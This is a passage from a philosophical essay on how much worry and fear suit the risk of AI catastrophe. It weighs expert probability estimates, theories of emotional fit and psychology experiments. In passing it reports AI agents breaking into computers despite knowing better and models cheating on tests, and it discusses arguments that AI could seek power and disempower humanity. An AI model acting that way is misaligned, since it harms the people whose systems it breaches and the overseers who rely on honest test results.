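In December 2021, Carlsmith published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes a table of the probabilities his reviewers gave for the same premises. The lowest precise total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose answers of 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98% multiply to 0.00002%, or one in five million. The total is this small mainly because he gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build and 0.5% to the premise that humanity will lose all its power.

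On the Possibility Threshold, worry can fit even a one in five million chance, because the chance isn't zero. On the Suspension Threshold, whether worry can fit depends on where the number comes from. It could fit if the number came from a lottery with five million slips. But Thorstad reached his figure by finding two steps of an argument close to incredible, which is more like how Fritz treats Bigfoot's medical research. If Thorstad's reasons are good, he can disbelieve in the catastrophe, and worry would be a mistake for him.

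The figure is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* says that the claims are imprecise and that the answers need only convey "a loose sense" of the reviewer's view. Multiplying six such numbers can also produce a result the reviewer didn't expect. Ben Garfinkel, whose answers came to 0.4%, said afterward that he was a little surprised and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

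Anyone who uses Thorstad's figure of one in five million also has to allow for a mistake in his reasoning. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that he is right, and would put the probability at 3% if he isn't. Her credence should then be about 0.3%, or 15,000 times his. To hold a credence as low as his, she would need to be nearly certain that the argument behind it is sound.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a better idea of that argument. Thorstad grants that power would help an agent with almost any goal. But money would help him with most of his goals, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe needs AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that the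 leading arguments, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish this. Showing that a system is misaligned isn't enough, since a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned without giving anyone a reason to fear it.

Thorstad is judging arguments here, not giving a new probability, and a bad argument that the dam will burst is no reason to believe that it will hold. To show that worry is unwarranted on the Suspension Threshold, he needs grounds for disbelief, and he offers some. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects that as systems train in more varied situations, their goals will go astray less often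 and less badly.

The first of these is now weak evidence. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can know the right answer without acting on it, and the agents involved were far more capable than the simple game-playing systems that Thorstad contrasts with language models. Still, Thorstad can fairly say that no known failure comes near the scale the argument needs. This seems enough to support a low credence, but not the confidence with which people dismiss Bigfoot. His 0.1% in particular looks hard to defend today. Changing that answer alone to 10% would raise the total to about one in 45,000.

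### A few percent

Another of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, put the chance at 3.5%. That easily passes the Possibility Threshold, but it is less obvious that it passes the Suspension Threshold. A person who hears there is a 3.5% chance of rain will usually say it isn't going to rain and leave the umbrella at home. If disbelieving something just means giving it a credence below 5%, then Tarsney disbelieves that the catastrophe will happen, and he shouldn't worry about it.

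But a cutoff at 5% would also rule out anxiety about the Terrible Lottery, where the chance is 0.1%. Anyone who shares Fritz's judgment about the lottery must either put the cutoff much lower, which would leave 3.5% well above it, or let it depend on the evidence and the stakes. If stakes matter, the cutoff should be lower for going extinct than for getting wet.

The evidence supports the same conclusion. Tarsney's six answers were 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, so he found no single step very unlikely. His total is low only because six things all have to go wrong. He has good reason to expect that at least one of them won't happen, but little reason to expect that of any particular one. In this one respect he is like the person waiting for the draw, who is also confident because of the arithmetic, not because anything would stop her slip from coming out. Outright disbelief would be premature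 for him, so a worry about AI based on his 3.5% would be warranted, while the same worry based on Thorstad's figure probably wouldn't be.

Many estimates are higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm when many people discovered that leading AI researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% or more. This followed a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which drew more than 110 million views. Someone with good evidence for such odds can't sensibly regard the matter as settled. Whether the evidence is good, and what to do when the estimates conflict, are separate problems.

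### Worry as something people do

*The Nature and Rationality of Worry* (Armitage, 2024) gives a rival account, in which worrying is an activity. A person who feels anxious starts to reason about how to avoid or prepare for a threat, or about whether it will happen. Worry is based on three beliefs: that the event would have bad consequences, that it is likely enough to take seriously, and that the available information doesn't establish whether it will occur.

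Armitage answers the Simple View with the belief about likelihood. Armitage asks why people aren't anxious all the time if a bad possibility is enough, and proposes that a threat has to pass a "subjective threshold" of likelihood before anyone feels anxious about it. A candidate who gets the interview questions in advance will be less anxious, because failure now seems less likely.

That is plausible as psychology, but Fritz also explains the missing anxiety by people's limited attention. And a subjective threshold only describes when somebody will worry, not when she should. If one person starts worrying at one in a hundred and another at one in ten million, and their estimates match the evidence, the threshold alone gives us no grounds for calling either of them wrong.

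The account is more useful as a test of the beliefs behind a worry. Armitage imagines a friend waiting to hear whether he has a serious disease called "worryitis". His doctor texts him that the result is negative, but he keeps worrying in case the text was an error. His worry is irrational because he, like the baseball fan, has enough information to settle the question. Armitage and Fritz nearly agree on this point, since believing that the information is insufficient is very close to having grounds for suspending judgment.

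Armitage also allows that people can worry rationally without being able to estimate the odds. A mother whose son is fighting abroad can rationally worry about him even if she can't say how likely he is to come to harm. Many people who worry about AI are more like her than like Carlsmith's reviewers. They have read that some experts are alarmed and that AI agents have broken into computers, but they have only a vague idea of the odds. Their worry can still be rational, but not if they think catastrophe is much more likely than their evidence suggests.

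Armitage gives the example of a friend who worries before a flight because he believes the plane may well crash. His mistake is overestimating the risk. But suppose he knew the true odds, which are well under one in a million for a single airline flight, and worried anyway. His evidence is largely statistical, so by Fritz's reasoning the flight might look like a lottery, and his worry might be warranted. I think the best reply is that he has other reasons to expect a safe landing. Trained pilots fly the plane, mechanics inspect it, and investigators have spent decades finding out why earlier planes crashed. There are no such reasons in the lottery, where nobody is working to keep your slip in the hat. AI developers do work to keep AI safe, but they have had much less practice, and they can't learn from an extinction as investigators learn from a crash.

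## How strong the fear should be

Someone whose worry about AI is warranted may still worry far too much or far too little. Fritz gives an example of too little. Suppose he learns for the first time that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster, and he feels only a slight twinge of anxiety, no stronger than the one he has when his niece is running carelessly around a playground and looks likely to stub her toe. Anxiety is a warranted response to the news, but his is much too weak for the danger.

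Fritz thinks it is hard to explain why anxiety could be too strong to fit its object but never too weak. People might conclude this because they complain about excessive anxiety much more often than about insufficient anxiety. On this view, the faintest anxiety a person can feel fits every worrisome thing, but the most extreme anxiety doesn't fit them all. Extreme anxiety is less healthy, and a friend would be quicker to suggest treatment for it, but those facts bear on whether the anxiety is good to have, so they can't explain a difference in fit.

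If a twinge of fear is too little, feeling nothing can hardly be enough. In earlier work, Fritz concluded from this that a person falls short whenever she lacks an anxiety that is warranted. *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* takes a milder view. Someone who loses $2.50 through a careless banking error can regret it slightly or shrug it off, and neither response gets the loss wrong. But shrugging when all one's loved ones are suddenly in serious danger does get something wrong. Fritz also distinguishes this apathy from merely having no emotion, as a rock has none. Someone who has never heard the arguments about AI has no response to assess, but someone who has followed them, thinks the chance of catastrophe is significant and is unmoved does have a response, and it may be too weak.

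Fritz thinks staying calm can be a mistake even when serious harm is unlikely. In a case he calls Dangerous Toy, he is watching a child play with a toy that has about a 5% chance of slipping and permanently blinding the child in one eye. An unbreakable transparent barrier prevents him from stepping in, so his anxiety can do no good. Fritz thinks his response would still be deficient if he gave the threat his full attention and stayed perfectly calm. He suggests that anyone who finds 5% too low imagine a higher figure. He asks anyone who thinks one eye isn't serious enough to suppose that the toy does slip, the child is in enormous pain, and he goes on watching just as calmly.

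If a 5% chance of one injury calls for anxiety, so do many other dangers. Fritz points out that an ordinary evening news bulletin includes several that are both more likely and worse. So AI is at most one of many things that a person could be at fault for not fearing. It also isn't obvious how AI compares with the toy, since a catastrophe with a 1% chance is less likely than the injury but worse. Comparing them requires some way to weigh probability against harm.

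### Probability times harm

Under the *proportionality condition* in Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, an emotion fits only if its object has the relevant evaluative property to a degree proportional to the emotion's strength. Slight shame about something very shameful fails the condition, and so does strong admiration for someone who is only a little admirable. For fear, the relevant property is danger, so stronger fear requires greater danger. Mason allows that a range of strengths may be proportional to the same object, and the condition doesn't specify how to measure danger.

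The obvious measure is probability times harm. Ware and Whittington (2020), in *The harvest of despair*, a study of fear and natural disasters, list this "statistical expectation value" among the common definitions of risk. Applied to fear, it gives a simple rule:

strength of fear = k × probability × harm

Here k is a constant that sets the scale. If either the probability or the harm doubles, the fear should double. None of the philosophers discussed here defends this as a rule for fear, but most people would try it first, and it sounds sensible for modest dangers.

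A 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people within the next twenty years amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance amounts to 1.6 billion. To compare these with Dangerous Toy, we can assume that a death is ten times as bad as the loss of an eye, which makes a 5% chance of losing an eye equivalent to 0.005 expected deaths. Under the rule, the fear of AI should then be 16 billion times as strong as the fear for the child if the chance is 1%, and 320 billion times as strong if it is 20%, but nobody can feel fear that strong.

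Setting the scale by the extinction risk instead doesn't help. If a 20% chance of extinction merits the greatest terror a person can feel, the toy merits one 320-billionth of that terror, which is effectively none. On this scale, a man with a vicious dog running at him would also be wrong to feel any noticeable fear. The gap is even wider if we count the future generations who would never exist as well as the people now alive.

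The rule would have other faults even if people could feel fear on that scale. A one in 8 billion chance that everyone will die and a 50% chance that two people will die both amount to one expected death, but hardly anyone would say that they merit the same fear. The first may be too unlikely to warrant any worry. The product is also largest when the harm is certain, but according to Blatter, fear is then no longer the fitting emotion, and dread, terror or despair takes its place.

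Ware and Whittington raise a different objection, to the use of probability as a measure of risk. A stretch of road with few accidents but many near misses seems dangerous, yet someone who estimated the risk from the number of past accidents would call it fairly safe. They propose to measure risk by how little would have to change for the harm to happen. This is a good objection to counting accidents, and it matters for AI because the number of past human extinctions will be zero whenever anyone estimates the risk. It is a weaker objection to the rule, because a sensible person would treat the near misses as evidence and raise her estimate of the probability. She would still have to multiply that better estimate by 8 billion, and the result would raise the same problem.

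### Rules that ask for less

There are several ways to hold that greater dangers merit greater fear without requiring the impossible. The table compares them with the simple rule, on a scale where the fear that fits Dangerous Toy is 1. The formulas behind the numbers are only illustrative, and no philosopher discussed here has proposed them.

| Rule | Fear at a 1% chance of extinction | Fear at a 20% chance | Standing of the rule |
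|---|---|---|---|
| Probability times harm | 16 billion | 320 billion | A standard measure of risk, applied to fear |
| Rank order only | More than 1 | More than at 1% | A weak reading of Mason's published condition |
| Strength that levels off | About 11 | About 12.5 | Construction |
| Cap set by human psychology | The most a person can feel | The most a person can feel | Construction; Fritz and *On caring* accept a limit on feeling, but not on what fits |
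| Separate roles for probability and stakes | About 1.5 | About 6.7 | Construction, with published relatives in Fritz and Blatter |

A rule about rank order requires the greater danger to get the stronger fear, but it doesn't set how strong either fear should be. People often criticize fears this way, for example by telling a friend that she should be more nervous about the drive to the airport than about the flight. The rule is more demanding than it looks, because the ranking has to include every other danger. If expected deaths determine the order, a 1% chance of human extinction from AI ranks far above a truck that is about to hit you, because the truck threatens only one person. So if the truck merits terror, AI merits at least as much, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%.

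Allowing ties would make the ranking less strict, and Fritz gives a reason to allow them. He thinks an emotion often has no single correct strength. Any shade from baby blue to deep blue may suit a room, and baby blue curtains don't clash with it merely because a middling blue would have been a safer choice. Similarly, two people could fear the same danger somewhat differently without either being mistaken. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to look for an exact figure. But it doesn't make mild concern fitting where the ranking implies terror. For that, the ranking would have to depend on something other than expected deaths.

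Another approach is to let the strength of fear level off as the danger grows. Suppose every tenfold increase in expected harm adds one unit of fear. A 1% chance of extinction is about ten such steps above the toy, so it merits a fear of about 11, which a person could feel. This rule is compatible with the last billion deaths being as bad as the first. The magnitude scale for earthquakes also adds one unit for every tenfold increase in measured shaking, without understating the large ones.

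This rule gives probability too little weight. If a woman who believed the chance of extinction was 20% learned that it was 1%, it would be some of the best news of her life. Yet under the rule, her fear should fall by only about a tenth.

A cap set by human psychology seems more plausible at first, since people's feelings do stop growing at some point. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment in which readers of a report of 10,000 deaths felt no sadder than readers of a report of five. *On caring*, an essay about charity, compares this limit to a meter that evolved for a circle of about 150 people and can't show a reading for billions. For fit, it matters whether the limit lowers the standard or only prevents people from meeting it. The essay supports the second view, since it says readers don't get to feel "the appropriate amount" of care, which implies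 that there is such an amount.

Fritz also thinks a standard can require more than anyone can do. Nobody's credences are perfectly coherent, and no sculptor's copy matches the model in every respect, but we understand what perfection would be in each case. If this is right, and the simple rule is too, a person who is as terrified as she can be is still not afraid enough of a 1% chance of extinction, and she falls even further short at 20%.

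Limiting merited fear to the most a human can feel might not keep it proportionate to the probability of extinction. The limit has some support, since fear is a human emotion. On D'Arms and Jacobson's account, as Mason quotes them, a dangerous thing merits "complete and immediate attention" to avoiding it, and attention can't be more than complete. But if probability times harm still determines how much fear is merited below the limit, both a 1% and a 20% chance of extinction reach it, and anyone who accepts either figure should be in permanent terror.

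It seems better to let the stakes determine how strong a fear would be if the harm were about to happen, and let the probability determine how much of that fear fits now. Suppose the fear of extinction can reach 100, the most a person can feel, and the fear of the child losing an eye can reach 30. If we multiply each maximum by the square root of the harm's probability, the toy merits a fear of about 7, a 1% chance of extinction merits 10, and a 20% chance merits about 45. People can feel fears of these strengths, and a person who revised her estimate of extinction from 20% to 1% could drop more than three quarters of her fear.

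The square root is there because multiplying by the probability itself would make the toy slightly more fearsome than a 1% chance of extinction, which is hard to believe. Someone who does believe it can leave the square root out. The maximum of 30 is equally arbitrary. Another drawback is that once the stakes are near the top of the scale, further deaths add almost nothing to the fear. That would be a terrible principle for deciding which disasters to prevent, but it is less objectionable for fear, which has to work within one person's life.

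Published accounts also separate badness from probability, though for other purposes. On Fritz's Simple View, anxiety doesn't fit a settled outcome, however bad it is, and Blatter lets probability determine which emotion fits. Neither offers a formula for how strong the emotion should be. Fritz says a threshold for required anxiety would have to depend on both badness and probability, but he doesn't say how.

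A comparison with a more familiar fear may be more useful than any of these formulas. Ware and Whittington cite Martha Nussbaum's remark that she doesn't fear every catastrophe anywhere, only damage that threatens her own cherished relationships and projects. An AI that killed everyone would kill the people a fearful person loves, so we can start with her fear for them and set aside the rest of the 8 billion. Suppose a mother's child is about to have an operation that kills one patient in a hundred. She will be frightened, probably very frightened, and it would be absurd to tell her to feel only a twinge. If the operation killed one patient in five, she would have reason to be much more afraid. A 1% chance of extinction includes a 1% chance that her child will die, along with everyone else, so it seems to merit at least as much fear as the operation with a 1% risk.

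The main weakness of the comparison is timing. The operation is this morning, whereas the catastrophe might come at any point in twenty years. A 20% chance spread evenly over twenty years is about one in 36,500 on any given day. An example from Fritz suggests that timing matters. Suppose you learn at eight in the morning that a loved one will have dangerous surgery today, and that you won't hear the result until one minute after midnight. It is fitting to be more anxious just before midnight than at noon, though the odds and the stakes are the same. So a fear of AI could be milder than the mother's on most days without being too weak, but it would be odd if it were never anything like hers.

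### What "strength" measures

The discussion so far assumes that the strength of fear can be measured on a single scale. But a person's heart may race over a danger that she forgets in ten minutes, while another danger hardly affects her pulse but keeps her reading until two in the morning, and it isn't clear which fear is stronger. Mason uses "strength" as a technical term for whatever aspects of an emotion bear on its proportionality, and initially leaves open whether these include bodily feelings.

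Mason's argument begins with a man called Tony, whose fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous. Yet Tony is desperate to get away from it and can't attend to anything else. His fear seems too strong, but it would fit if fit were only a matter of accurate representation. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Peter has betrayed a friend, and his guilt moves him to make amends just as much as it should, but it represents the betrayal as less serious than it was. Mason concludes that an emotion fits only if it represents its object accurately and the balance of the right kind of reasons supports what it motivates the person to do.

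Psychologists call this kind of motivation *control precedence*. Fear prepares the body for quick action, directs attention to the threat and to ways out, and interrupts whatever the person was doing. Mason thinks this explains much of how fear feels, since a faster pulse and breathing are partly the body preparing to act. How intense a fear feels then matters for fit mainly because of what produces the feeling, so a pounding heart isn't a further requirement for a fear of AI to be strong enough.

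On this account, two people can both rightly put the chance of extinction at 1% and yet differ in whether their fears fit. One, like Tony, can think of nothing else. The other finds the subject unsettling, wants to know more and gets on with her work. Her fear could be too weak if the chance were 20%, because a danger that large would give her more reason to let it disrupt her plans. The exception is for emotions that can lack motivation without being defective. Mason's example is indignation at Severus Snape's cruelty to Harry Potter, which needn't move anyone to hold Snape to account, because Snape doesn't exist. The exception doesn't obviously cover an AI catastrophe, which may be hypothetical but isn't fictional.

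*On caring* advises people to let the multiplication guide their actions even if their feelings can't follow it. In one of its stories, a student decides that he would spend three minutes washing a single bird after an oil spill. He then works out that, with thousands of oiled birds, he cares to the extent of at least two months' hard work. By the same reasoning, a voter could support twenty times as much spending on AI safety if the chance of catastrophe were 20% rather than 1%. This may be an excellent way to decide what to do, but it doesn't settle how strong the fear should be. A person can set up a monthly donation without fear seizing her attention, and D'Arms's alien, which has no emotions, could set one up just as easily.

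To save the view that fit is accuracy, D'Arms has suggested that attention and motivation may be part of how an emotion represents its object, so that a more gripping fear represents a greater danger. Tony's fear would then be inaccurate after all. Mason replies with a case of resentment over a minor offense. Ten years later the memory no longer troubles the person much, but he may see just as clearly how serious the offense was. Something similar must be true of many people who have worried about AI for a long time. Their estimate of the danger hasn't changed, and they can explain it as well as ever, but it no longer keeps them awake. It would be strange to say that they now represent the danger as smaller.

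Mason doesn't settle whether such fading is fitting. Oded Na'aman, in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, argues that fit can depend on how long an emotion has lasted, so grief may fittingly diminish even though the loss is just as great. Fritz doubts that anxiety works this way in general, because it is fitting for anxiety to grow during the wait for news of the surgery. But that wait ends at a definite time. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, so there is less reason to expect the fear to build. It might reasonably fade while nothing changes and return when there is new evidence.

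The time a person spends feeling a fear is a poor guide to whether the fear is strong enough. Ware and Whittington cite interviews from 2003 in Trecastagni, a large village 18 kilometers from the summit of Mount Etna. Three months earlier, the volcano had thrown up a column of ash visible from space. Asked for three major sources of concern, residents named the lack of social life more than twice as often as the volcano. Ware and Whittington wonder whether small worries were crowding out a large one, or whether calm about the volcano let people plan for a decent life there. The interviews alone can't show which is true. Mason distinguishes an episode of emotion from the disposition to have such episodes, and a villager who rarely thinks about Etna may still be properly terrified when the ground shakes.

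A person who puts the chance of extinction over twenty years at 1% needn't spend much of her week on it. But when she does think about it, she should feel more than a twinge, enough fear to make her stop and want to know whether the figure is right. At 20%, a fear that never went beyond that would be hard to defend. She would probably feel real dread at times, including when she makes decisions that look twenty years ahead, such as whether to retrain or how to save for old age. More precise advice would require justifying one of the formulas, and no one has done that yet.

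Some emotions also change the thing they respond to, which can make it hard to know how strong they should be. A man who lies awake pitying himself over a bad night makes the night worse. Intense self-pity may make it bad enough to merit intense pity, while mild self-pity may leave it bad enough to merit only mild pity. Either strength would turn out to be right, so he can't tell beforehand which he should feel. Fear of extinction mostly avoids this problem, because being afraid adds almost nothing to the harm of everyone dying. But fear could change the odds of extinction. If a frightened public demanded precautions that worked, its fear would become too strong for the remaining danger, and if everyone stayed calm and did nothing, their calm might become a mistake. One person's fear changes the odds too little for this to matter, so she can treat everyone else's reaction as part of her evidence.

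## Electric shocks and extinction: what people's fear responds to

Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 20% should become much more afraid. Psychologists can't use extinction to test whether people's fear actually works this way, but they have threatened volunteers with electric shocks at various odds and asked the public how bad the end of humanity would be.

### What people would pay to avoid a shock

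Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some participants read that the chance was 1%, others that it was 99%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give the median payments as $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead of a shock, the medians were $1 and $18. Making the bad outcome 99 times as likely therefore raised the median payment by less than half for the shock, but 18-fold for the penalty.

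Standard theories of choice assume that a given probability carries the same weight whatever the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest this may be true of different sums of money but not of outcomes that stir different amounts of feeling. Someone who pictures an electric shock pictures the same thing whether its probability is 1% or 99%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this *probability neglect*, and think it helps explain why people overreact to terrorism, snipers and other dreadful but unlikely dangers.

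These prices don't measure fear, though. Someone could be far more nervous at 99% than at 1% and still think $10 is plenty to pay to avoid a harmless shock. People can also easily work out that avoiding a 99% chance of losing $20 is worth a little under $20, but few know what avoiding a shock is worth to them. And since each participant saw only one probability, nobody had to explain why avoiding the shock was worth just $3 more at 99% than at 1%.

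There is also some reason to doubt the shock result, because a companion experiment from the same paper failed to replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When they imagined that they would certainly get what they chose, 35% preferred the kiss, compared with 70% when they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 participants in *Many Labs 2*, the figures were 51% and 47%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments, so the shock result has been neither directly confirmed nor refuted.

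People seem to neglect probability less when the shocks are real. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries whose outcomes were actual shocks. They gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, much as people do when they stand to lose money. On the curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to choices about money losses in 1992, a 1% chance counts as about 4%, and a 10% chance as about 17%. Raising the chance from 1% to 10% would then multiply its effect on a choice by about four, rather than ten.

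Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. At Harvard, the mean was about $59 for a risk of one in a million and $241 for one in 100,000. The amount rose fourfold for a tenfold increase in risk, which is roughly in line with the ordinary curve. But when the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the means were $211 and $250. The description hardly changed what students would pay to eliminate the larger risk, but it more than tripled what they would pay to eliminate the smaller one. The groups were tiny (one had 13 students), so these results are weak evidence.

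If the pattern is real, the way people picture an outcome can affect their fear more than its probability does. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) collects evidence that fear depends on how vividly people imagine an outcome, which can make fear too weak as well as too strong. In one experiment, people offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from all causes, which includes terrorism. Yet flood insurance is hard to sell even at heavily subsidized prices. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy insurance, and a higher estimate of the chance of another one doesn't fully explain the difference.

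Nobody has been through an AI catastrophe, so people have to imagine one. One person may picture Skynet and another a line on a graph, and they could feel very differently about the same 10% risk. Anger at whoever created the risk may also increase fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues in which people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements, even when the statistical risk was the same. The effect of outrage was almost as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Someone furious with AI companies may find their products more frightening for that reason alone.

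### Stress at even odds

A different experiment with real shocks tracked people's stress as the odds changed. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues had 45 volunteers play 320 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, they saw one of two rocks on a screen and predicted whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the left hand. Correct guesses earned five pence each but did not prevent the shocks. The chance of a snake under a given rock was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and it could change every 26 to 38 rounds, so the volunteers had to keep revising their estimates. They rated their stress 65 times during the game.

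From each person's guesses, the researchers inferred what probability of a shock that person expected in each round. Stress didn't simply rise with this probability. The best predictor was what the researchers call *irreducible uncertainty*, which is the probability of a shock multiplied by the probability of no shock:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

This comes to 0.09 when p is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and 0.09 again when it is 90%. So people tended to feel most stressed when they thought a shock was as likely as not, and less stressed when they were nearly sure of one. Their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. Recent shocks also raised their stress, so uncertainty wasn't the only factor. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, also found high anxiety at even odds, using cues that were followed by a shock always, half the time, or never.

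This would be odd for fear, since a person with a 90% chance of a shock is in more danger than a person with a 50% chance, and the harm still isn't certain. The pattern fits anxiety much better, because anxiety's formal object is problematic uncertainty. A shock is just as much of a problem at 90% as at 50%, but there is less uncertainty about whether it will come. The information anxious people look for is also most useful when both outcomes seem equally likely.

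The volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely also made better predictions, though the correlation was modest (0.37 for the stress ratings). De Berker and colleagues take this as a sign that stress helps people learn under uncertainty. But people who keep good track of the odds might instead just have more accurate odds to feel stressed about. Either way, stress followed the volunteers' own estimates more closely than it followed the true probabilities, as one would expect, since people can only respond to the odds as they see them.

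If worry about AI behaves like this, someone whose estimate of catastrophe rises from 50% to 90% may become calmer even though she thinks the danger has grown. So calm in a person with a very high p(doom) doesn't show that she disbelieves her estimate. Anxiety that followed the formula would track the danger better at low probabilities. Between 1% and 10%, p × (1 − p) grows about ninefold, so anxiety would rise almost in proportion to the probability. But the chance of a snake in the game was never below 10% or above 90%, so the results don't show whether people's anxiety follows the formula that far down.

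The formula also gives the same value at 1% as at 99%, which makes Rottenstreich and Hsee's $7 and $10 a little less puzzling. Perhaps people were paying partly to end the suspense. That can't be the whole explanation, because the $20 penalty was just as uncertain as the shock. Some of the volunteers' stress in the guessing game may have come from having to guess, because when the chance of a snake was 50%, they could neither tell whether a shock was coming nor earn money by skill.

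### Everyone, or nearly everyone

People might also respond too little to how bad an outcome would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

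Parfit thought the last step was much worse, because only extinction destroys the whole of humanity's future. Just 23% of the British participants, 19% of the Americans and 37% of a group of Oxford students agreed. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 28 took the same version and gave the expected ranking, and 24 of them thought the last step was worse.

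The public's answers were easy to shift. When British participants were reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, 50% thought the last step was worse. That share rose to 77% when participants were told that the survivors' descendants would have a future without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often overlook the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. This is plausible, although asking people to "please remember to consider" those consequences also hints at the answer the researchers expect.

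Participants judged how bad the outcomes would be, and a person can judge extinction uniquely bad without fearing it. The majority's answer also isn't clearly a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should find the first step worse. A survey can't settle how much weight to give to people who would exist only if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about it.

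For fear in particular, the majority may well be right. If the smaller catastrophe strikes at random, a mother has an 80% chance of losing her child in it, and in the larger one she is certain to. So most of what she has to fear is already present in the smaller one. She might also fear for the human future, but if she doesn't, she may still understand the size of the disaster. The shock experiments are different, because nobody would defend the view that a 99% chance of a shock is hardly worse than a 1% chance.

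### Estimates and priorities

To learn whether people who give higher odds of an AI catastrophe also worry about it more, researchers would have to ask the same people for both an estimate and a rating of their worry. Surveys of that kind are hard to find. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but they asked about extinction from any cause, and about how high a priority society should give to preventing it.

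The median American in their surveys put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers seem to suggest that people would prioritize preventing extinction if they thought it was likely enough.

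The team's experiments make that doubtful. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they thought preventing it should come first, from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to choose between preventing extinction and spending on things like healthcare and education, they gave extinction about the same priority as the other participants did.

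In another experiment, some people received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probability by harm. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who didn't take the training, but the two groups' priorities were almost identical. The trained group wanted nearly as high a probability before putting extinction first (20%, against 22%). This counts against the explanation that the training also taught people to take small chances more seriously, which offset their lower estimates. Coleman and colleagues suspect that priorities are relatively fixed.

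Worry may be less fixed than priorities. A woman could lie awake over extinction and still think a hospital should get the money, because she knows what a hospital would do with it. Her worry might ease if she came to think extinction less likely, even if her priorities didn't change. So these results are a reason not to assume that feelings follow estimates, but they don't show how closely feelings follow them.

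### What a strong fear is evidence of

People sometimes treat the strength of a fear as a sign of how large the danger is. They may say that so many experts wouldn't be this frightened for nothing, or that they themselves feel strongly that something is wrong. As with the roofer's warning, this reasoning works only if a smaller danger would have caused less fear.

Suppose a woman thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1% or 10%, and finds the two figures equally plausible. Suppose also that 60% of people like her would be strongly afraid if the chance were 1%, and 70% if it were 10%. Noticing that she is strongly afraid should raise her confidence in the higher figure only slightly, from 50% to about 54%, and noticing that she is calm should lower it only to about 43%.

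Sunstein and Zeckhauser write mostly about overreaction because they assume that most dreadful outcomes are very unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for razor blades in Halloween candy, but people disagree about whether it holds for an AI catastrophe. If someone would be equally afraid at a 1% chance and a 20% chance, her fear may be too strong for the first or too weak for the second, so knowing that she neglects probability doesn't tell us which mistake she is making.

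She may not be making either. A fear that ignores the odds can still happen to be the right size, just as a scale stuck at 70 kilos gives the correct weight for anyone who weighs 70 kilos. The fear would then fit by luck, like the superstitious man's fear of the black dog.

Feelings are better evidence than this when people have been able to check them against outcomes. The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh probably learns something from his anxiety, because he has seen how hundreds of earlier patients did. The volunteers in the snake game had 320 rounds of practice and learned within seconds whether each guess was right. A researcher who has tested many AI models may have a good sense of when the next one is about to cheat on a test, and her colleagues would be wise to listen if she seems uneasy. But nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, so her dread of extinction is weaker evidence.

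### A standard that nobody meets

One might object that people can't be required to make their fear follow the odds if nobody is able to do it. On this objection, nobody can feel the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction, so the proportionality condition doesn't apply to such fears, and it is no mistake to feel equally afraid at either figure.

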